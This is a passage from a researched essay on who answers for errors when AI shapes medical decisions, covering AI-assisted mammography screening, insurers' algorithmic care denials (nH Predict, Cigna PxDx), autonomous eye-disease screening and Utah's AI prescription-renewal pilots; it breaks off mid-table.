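Suppose that the AI gives a woman's scan a score of 5, so only one radiologist reads it. The radiologist clears the scan, and a year later she has breast cancer. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision on recall to radiologists is a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements, given the legal uncertainty about letting an AI read scans alone. That makes the radiologist answerable for the decision not to recall her, but it leaves open who answers for the scan not having a second reader.

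When breast cancer is diagnosed between screenings, there is often no reading error to answer for. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with these interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 69% of cases, and the other 31% were potential misses.

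This allows a rough estimate of how many visible interval cancers in MASAI had only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. If the same was true in MASAI, the other 55%, or about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group, had a single reader. If 31% of those were visible, the estimate is 14. The real number is probably lower, since a visible cancer is more likely to get a high score, and a second reader would have caught only some of them. The programme can reasonably weigh this against the 76 additional cancers found, but nobody can tell a particular woman whether a second reader would have seen her cancer.

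The radiologist in the example had the scan, the authority to recall the woman, and more than two years' experience, which the trial required for single reading. It is less certain that the radiologist had enough time, because Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 scans an hour, or 72 seconds each, and did not measure it. A radiologist in this position can fairly answer for a careless reading. But careful radiologists also miss visible cancers, which is why double reading exists. The organisation that decided to drop double reading for most women should answer for the extra misses that result and for checking that the AI's scores remain accurate. This fits the American Medical Association's principle that liability belongs with whoever was best placed to know of a harm and prevent it.

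An inquiry that considered only who signed off the scan would put the single reader in a moral crumple zone. The reader's position is especially awkward because a low score removes the colleague who might have caught a mistake and also indicates to the remaining radiologist that cancer is unlikely. If that score is wrong, it weakens both safeguards.

### Why wrong AI ratings did so much harm in an experiment

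The 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, shows that a wrong rating can strongly influence radiologists. The participants sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step. After the ten correct suggestions mentioned in the previous section, the purported AI gave 40 more, of which 12 were deliberately wrong. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time, though this group had only five members.

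AI helped radiologists find more cancers in MASAI but misled them badly in this experiment, where it was wrong in 30% of the test cases. In MASAI, fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed at screening or before the next round, so the AI could have missed one of these cancers in fewer than 1% of scans.

False alarms were far more common in MASAI, since about 13 out of 14 women with the top score had no cancer found at screening. But two radiologists read those scans, and radiologists seem to be better at dismissing a false alarm than at noticing what an AI has missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. As mentioned earlier, these readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. But they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women the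 AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they read the scans without the AI, AuntMinnie reports.

The two studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong and when it was right, and counted any departure from the correct category as an error. MASAI counted the cancers found among everyone screened. An AI can help find more cancers overall even if it makes radiologists much less accurate in the cases it gets wrong.

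Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI gives 80 of them a high score. Without the AI, radiologists find 64 of those 80 cancers and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 74. With the AI, they find 74 of the 80 but, reassured by the low scores, only 6 of the other 20, for a total of 80. Screening finds six more cancers overall, but four women with low scores lose a diagnosis they would otherwise have had. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to the 73.8% and 80.5% in the trial.

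MASAI's published results can't rule out a loss of this kind, because the researchers didn't run the AI on the scans of the women who had double reading. Allegretto reports that they are now doing so, which will let them compare how radiologists performed on similar low-scoring scans with and without the AI.

Accountability may also help explain the difference. No patient's care depended on the ratings in the experiment, whereas the radiologists in MASAI were making decisions about real women. Dratsch suggests in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a Radiological Society of North America release, that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias.

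Radiologists may come to rely on the AI more as they get used to it. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust may explain the difference. That trust is useful while the AI performs well, but an update to the AI or the X-ray machine could change the AI's error rate without anyone noticing. For this reason, an editorial described by Hall recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on scans from its own population.

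### Wider use since the trial

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. In November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will test whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

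AI can also help decide who is offered extra care. Women could enter another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, if their mammogram was normal but their AI score was in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. If a health service adopted the same cut-off, a woman just below it would not be offered a scan, and no clinician would have considered whether she needed one.

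## Insurance doctors and algorithms that predict how much care a patient needs

In the Swedish trial, an AI's score determined how many radiologists read a scan. In American health insurance, a prediction can influence how long an insurer pays for a patient's care. The clinicians who make that decision work for a company that saves money when they refuse coverage.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In 2023 more than 31 million of them were in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits with public money. Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that offers daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer reviews the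 case while the patient is still in the facility. If it stops paying, the patient has to win an appeal, pay the bill or leave.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. One of naviHealth's main products is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated it in a series of articles based on internal documents and interviews with staff.

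As Ross and Herman (2023) describe it, a care coordinator enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of about six million past patients and produces a report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

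This kind of estimate is an average, so it can be wrong for every patient even when it is right on average. If five of ten similar patients stayed for 10 days and the other five for 24, the average is 17 days, which is wrong by a week for all ten. Patients who are sicker than average tend to need longer than the software predicts.

The database also shows how long people stayed, which isn't the same as how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that the length of a stay also depends on family support and what patients can afford. If past patients went home early because their insurers stopped paying, the software will treat early discharge as normal. When the articles appeared, naviHealth had published no study of how accurate the predictions were.

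Still, there are good reasons to predict how much care a patient will need. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and many patients recover better at home. Several former naviHealth employees told the reporters that the software helped them understand what patients were likely to need, but they objected to how managers applied it.

### Who can approve and who can deny

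UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. A coordinator can approve care but can't deny it. If the coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the facility, a medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides, so a physician is involved in every denial.

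According to UnitedHealth, nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. Coordinators also use it to help set the date of the next review, but they make the final decision. UnitedHealth says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even on this account, the prediction has some influence on coverage because it affects when somebody considers whether to stop paying. A patient reviewed on day 17 could lose coverage that week, but would keep it until at least day 30 if the review were held then.

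Ross and Herman found much more influence than that. They report that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the software had projected. In 2021, coordinators complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

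In at least one case, a medical director did cite the prediction. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, lost her coverage on day 17, after the software had estimated 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019 with a different insurer, so it doesn't disprove what UnitedHealth says about its own patients. But it shows that a denial can carry a physician's signature and still draw heavily on the prediction.

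Sending a case to a physician doesn't always protect the patient. Approval is the only decision a naviHealth coordinator can make alone, but until November 2023 the company's rules barred coordinators from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Those requests went straight to a physician. UnitedHealth said the cases were complex enough to need one, but employees told Ross and Herman that the physicians nearly always refused. Neither side offered denial rates.

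### The 1% target

In 2022 naviHealth set its coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the software had projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days to meet the 2023 target, so a coordinator could still give one patient an extra week if others left early.

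That flexibility is smaller than it looks. Suppose that the predictions are right on average, but that the stay each patient needs typically differs from a 17-day estimate by about eight days in either direction. Over 100 patients, chance alone would typically put the total about 80 days, or nearly 5%, above or below the predicted 1,700. A coordinator who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed the limit about four times in ten, and could meet it reliably only by ending some stays early. The eight days are an assumption, since naviHealth has published no figure, but a somewhat smaller or larger spread gives a similar result.

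Former coordinators said that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care, and that supervisors didn't judge employees on it alone. The company also said it was "false" that naviHealth gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care.

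Both accounts could be partly true, because the target could affect patients without reaching the physicians. Each extra day a coordinator approved counted against them, but referring the case to a physician for a possible denial did not. The same software's prediction of 17 days is information to a coordinator who is free to disregard it, but close to a limit for one who could lose their job for disregarding it too often.

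Lynch also had to face the families, some of whom screamed at her. She told them that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. Coordinators like her are in a mild version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Gene Lokken and the lawsuit

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, who was 91, fell at home and broke his leg and ankle. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, summarises what his family's complaint says happened next. Lokken began to recover, and in June an orthopaedic doctor ordered intensive physical therapy. Around 20 July his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, ended his coverage, saying he could safely leave the facility. The family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

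His estate and that of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023 on behalf of everyone in the same position, and more patients joined later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached court.

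The court has not found that any of these allegations are true. At this stage a judge must assume they are and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim. Evidence from outside the lawsuit, such as the documents about the 1% target, supports some of them. A Senate subcommittee's staff also reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using the company and its software at the same time, so the increase doesn't show which of them was responsible.

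In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. Federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers make coverage decisions, so the court could not consider under state law whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

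The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, not on whether they were right. This may be hard to settle because physicians apparently did issue the denials, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the physicians' involvement did not amount to making a decision. This kind of claim also gives future patients only weak protection. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, advise insurers to make their working practices match what their policies promise, but an insurer could also close the gap by promising less.

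On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a large set of documents, some dating back to 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. It may withhold the source code, data and medical guidelines behind the software. Without these, the plaintiffs will struggle to test the accuracy of the predictions, but the staff records are more relevant to whether anyone was free to depart from the predictions.

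The order does not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage. The judge gave UnitedHealth an extra month to comply, until 29 April, because of the volume of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In September the court allowed the company to amend its defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. Under the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, though that date may slip. The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

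### Why the "90% error rate" is not an error rate

The widely repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the original complaint, where it is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The table applies both figures to 10,000 denials, treating the 0.2% as a share of denials. It also includes figures for another insurer, Cigna, for comparison. In 2023, according to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee wrote that Cigna's Medicare Advantage patients appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded.

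| | Figures in the UnitedHealth complaint | Cigna Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 20 | 2,000 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,600 |
| Upheld | 2 | 400 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,000 |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 0.18% | 16% |

If we trust the outcome of every appeal, at least 18 of the 10,000 denials in the first column were wrong and at least two were right. The other 9,980 could all have been right or all wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is well below 90%. But the patients who don't appeal may also be the sickest, or have nobody to make the phone calls. The Cigna figures are more informative, despite the lower reversal rate, because they show that at least 16% of the denials were overturned.

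A denial may be reversed because new medical records have arrived or because the insurer wants to end the dispute, so a reversal doesn't always prove a mistake. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court, which would make some of the reversals a legal tactic. A denial upheld on appeal may also be wrong. Lokken lost his appeals, so his case would count among the upheld denials.

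The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, at least for rehabilitation. Ross and Herman report that Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2022. If those were 0.2% of such denials, insurers would have issued over 113 million denials that year to about 31 million members. The real appeal rate for these denials must have been much higher, and the 0.2% probably describes a broader group of insurance claims.

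None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict, which produces a number of days, not a denial. Measuring its accuracy would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients needed. Independent clinicians could measure the error rate of the denials only by reviewing a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed.

### Cigna's batches of denials

It is disputed whether naviHealth's physicians exercised judgement, but there is much stronger evidence that Cigna's doctors did not. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which is far simpler than nH Predict. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular conditions, and software flagged any claim where the test or treatment didn't match the condition. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files,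 and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for most of the denials: one denied 121,000 claims, and the other two denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. The figures come from a company spreadsheet that tracked cases under the heading "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers were denials. The laboratory findings on time pressure hardly apply here, because nobody could read a medical history in 1.2 seconds.

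Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that doctors review claims only after the patient has had the treatment, and that the system therefore doesn't deny anyone care. It also called the claim that doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain how. After publication it listed four complaints about the article, none of them about the number of denials or the time spent on them.

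Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it on different grounds. He said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. This would be a reasonable argument for openly automating a rule about billing codes. But Cigna told patients that their treatment wasn't "medically necessary", and put a doctor's name to that clinical judgement.

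Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters about a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test necessary, seven months after he had it. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna's doctors, like naviHealth's medical directors, were formally in the loop. But if the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped automated decisions. The list determined the outcome, so the people who approved the list were better placed to answer for that outcome than the doctors who signed.

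### What the rules require of the clinician

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, rather than on software that doesn't account for them. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. The regulations also require insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

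California's SB 1120 also requires a clinician to make or review denials, and more states passed laws in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI take part in decisions but forbids it to issue a denial until a qualified person has completed a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgement the AI may not override. Insurers don't have to tell patients or doctors that they use AI. Iowa has also allowed AI in decisions about advance approval since July 2026, subject to limits.

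The Medicare rule requires doctors to consider each patient's medical history, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would break it. But the rule doesn't set a minimum time for a review, limit how many cases a clinician handles, or stop an employer from measuring staff against a prediction. The agency also bars only decisions based on the prediction "alone", so a physician could give it a great deal of weight and cite one other reason.

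Laws requiring doctors to review denials are hard to enforce because a signed denial looks the same whether the doctor spent 20 minutes on it or one second. Many states already had such laws for medical denials when Cigna was using PxDx, and Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" would find it difficult to comply with the state's law. Reporters, rather than regulators, exposed the practice after seeing an internal spreadsheet.

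State laws also leave many patients out. Judge Tunheim dismissed claims under the insurance and consumer laws of California, Minnesota and Oregon because Medicare law displaces them, and the same reasoning would probably keep SB 1120 from applying to Medicare Advantage. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, limits how states can regulate employers' health plans. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews the law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to avoid these limits by regulating the companies that sell the software. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, much as makers of medical devices do.

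That would help with the accuracy of the predictions, about which the public knows almost nothing, but it would do less about how an insurer uses them. An accurate estimate of 17 days could pass every test as a planning aid and still become a limit once an employer sets its staff a 1% target.

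## AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions without a clinician

UnitedHealth and Cigna both maintained that doctors made their coverage decisions. Other companies openly sell software that replaces a clinician in one narrow task. Software that tests for diabetic eye disease has been sold in the United States since 2018, and in January 2026 Utah began a trial of software that renews prescriptions. When no clinician decides the individual case, someone else has to answer for mistakes, and in both examples that is mainly the company.

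### The test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device it allowed to give a screening result for the disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

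A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs each eye twice. The software checks the quality of the photographs and asks for new ones if necessary. It then recommends that patients with signs of more than mild retinopathy see an eye specialist and that the others be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs remain unusable, the patient also goes to a specialist.

The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. People with symptoms such as blurred vision need a specialist instead. The software checks only for retinopathy, so a patient it clears could still have glaucoma.

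The company first had to pass a clinical trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Before it began, the company fixed the software and set targets of detecting more than 85% of people with the disease and clearing more than 82.5% of those without it. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software referred 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. It missed 25 people, about 4% of those it cleared.

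A specialist might have caught the disease in some of those 25 patients, but only if they had gone to one. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) compared the AI test with ordinary referral in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way saw one. Of the patients with a positive AI result, 64% then went to a specialist. If we combine these figures with the accuracy from the adult trial, about 56 of every 100 people with the disease would reach a specialist through the AI test, compared with 22 through ordinary referral. This estimate is rough because the two trials studied different age groups.

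Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), written with Tobey and Char, that creators of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm when clinics use it properly and for its authorised purpose. The company carries malpractice insurance. A family doctor who orders the test therefore shouldn't have to answer for it if the AI misreads a photograph that family doctors aren't trained to read. The doctor still answers for testing a patient with blurred vision, or for failing to pass on a referral. Responsibility can be divided this clearly because the task is so narrow.

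### How Utah's prescription renewals work

Renewing a prescription is a less clearly defined task. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products, and it has done so for Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

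A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match and searches a database for a more recent version of the prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI.

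The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. It must send a case to a Utah-licensed physician if the database shows a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports a $4 fee and a free video visit for patients the AI doesn't clear, so each refusal takes up a doctor's time at the company's expense.

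According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the list had 192 drugs, and the state has since removed one. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, describes most of them as low-risk. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and a mistake with these drugs can be fatal.

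Doctronic submitted much weaker evidence than the makers of the eye test. Its main study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. Their leading diagnoses matched in 81% of cases and their treatment plans in 99.2%, but the study didn't cover renewals, and Doctronic's two founders co-wrote it. Utah is gathering evidence while the system is in use instead of requiring a trial beforehand. Physicians review every renewal in the first two phases and only a sample in the third.

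Two later pilots follow the same pattern. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a Nolla Health system that issues first prescriptions for acne creams.

| | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
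| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly |

In the first phase, a physician reviews Doctronic's renewal decisions before patients take the drug. In the second, a patient may have taken the drug before anyone reviews the decision. In the third, at least 90% of renewals get no physician review unless someone escalates them, which makes those renewals automated decisions.

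### What the first months showed

When Utah announced its pilot with Doctronic, it described itself as the first state to evaluate "autonomous AI" for prescription renewals (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). But seven months later the pilot was still in phase 1, and doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

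In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. For every 100 requests, the first physician therefore questioned six or seven recommended renewals, and both physicians questioned about two. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious.

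These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a side effect it hadn't asked about. The sample was small. Utah has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

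Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion, which must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall below those thresholds.

About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the state thought they posed little danger to ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients. The State of Utah's later presentation, *Healthcare AI*, lists changes including stricter health-record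 requirements and new terms to clarify liability.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that its AI has been too cautious and that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare patients some unnecessary delays, but the phase 1 safety figures would then come from a more cautious system than the one that eventually renews prescriptions without a clinician.

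### The medical objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

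The state refused, and officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reply addresses the objection only for phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about the AI acting without a physician. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The board and Doctronic disagree partly about what the AI replaces. The board described renewal as a careful reassessment, but Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is the usual practice, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what patients get now. To find out, the state would have to compare the AI's renewals with a sample of ordinary ones, not just ask physicians whether they agree with the AI.

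National physician groups have objected too. The American College of Physicians asked the board to press for physician oversight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability".

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, though it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

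By October 2026, Utah had nevertheless approved three more health pilots, including Nolla's, and was asking the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. Mello had warned that approving one use of AI can quickly give it a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. Utah approved AI for first prescriptions without having published any results from a renewal system acting alone.

### Whether a company can answer as a doctor does

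Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for running and monitoring the system, and a patient it harms keeps every legal remedy, including the right to sue, even though no physician takes part in the decision. Doctronic must also cover any losses the state agencies suffer. It says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, though the agreement sets no minimum coverage.

A physician's name still appears on the prescription. Utah has agreed not to discipline physicians for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair, since it protects them from blame for a renewal they don't control. But a patient who reads the label would naturally assume that the physician had approved the drug.

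A doctor owes the patient a duty of care, and one who makes a mistake may have to explain it and may lose their licence. Doctronic has to log each step of a renewal decision, so a physician could partly explain the decision by telling the patient which questions the AI asked and what the guideline recommended. The log wouldn't necessarily show why the AI treated a particular answer as harmless, and any reasons the AI writes down may not be what produced its decision. Utah also waived the rule that would have required the AI to keep telehealth records and make them available to the patient. A patient who doubts the eye test can have it checked more easily, because a specialist can look at the same photographs.

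Doctronic has no medical licence to lose, but Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doing so would stop the service for every patient in the state, so Utah may be reluctant to do it over one bad renewal. The company could also continue elsewhere, and it has been in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Yet no one at the company stands to lose their career over a particular patient the way a doctor might.

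The duty of care is the least settled of these. A doctor must treat a patient as a reasonable doctor would, which can include noticing a problem the patient didn't mention. Companies owe duties to their customers as well, but Mello says the courts haven't worked out how liability applies to this kind of AI, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. A patient might have to prove that the software was defective, which could be harder and more expensive than proving that a doctor was careless.

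Unlike a doctor, a company can correct a fault for every future patient at once. This makes it well placed to answer for the system's overall error rate, though less well placed to answer to a patient for a single decision.

### How a human check can make decisions worse

A permanent requirement that a physician approve every AI decision may do more harm than good if the AI is more accurate than the physician.

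Suppose an AI decides whether to renew 1,000 prescriptions and gets 900 right. A physician reviews every decision but can't tell the AI's errors from its successes, so overrides 10% of each. The physician corrects 10 of the 100 errors but reverses 90 of the 900 correct decisions, which leaves 820 right, compared with 900 if the physician had approved everything without looking.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a physician who reviews its decisions improves the result only by overriding errors at more than nine times the rate at which they override correct decisions. In 1,000 cases, a physician who overrides 60% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions fixes 60 and spoils 45, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 915. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the physician has to override errors at more than 99 times the rate for correct decisions. A human check therefore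 becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, unless the reviewer improves too. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who departs from a risk score.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found signs of this problem in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the people's results when they were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI's own results when it was better than them. The experiments covered many fields besides medicine, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones.

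Later experiments with doctors used language models. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues had 20 doctors list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a system that compared its assessment with theirs and pointed out where the two disagreed.

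| | Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
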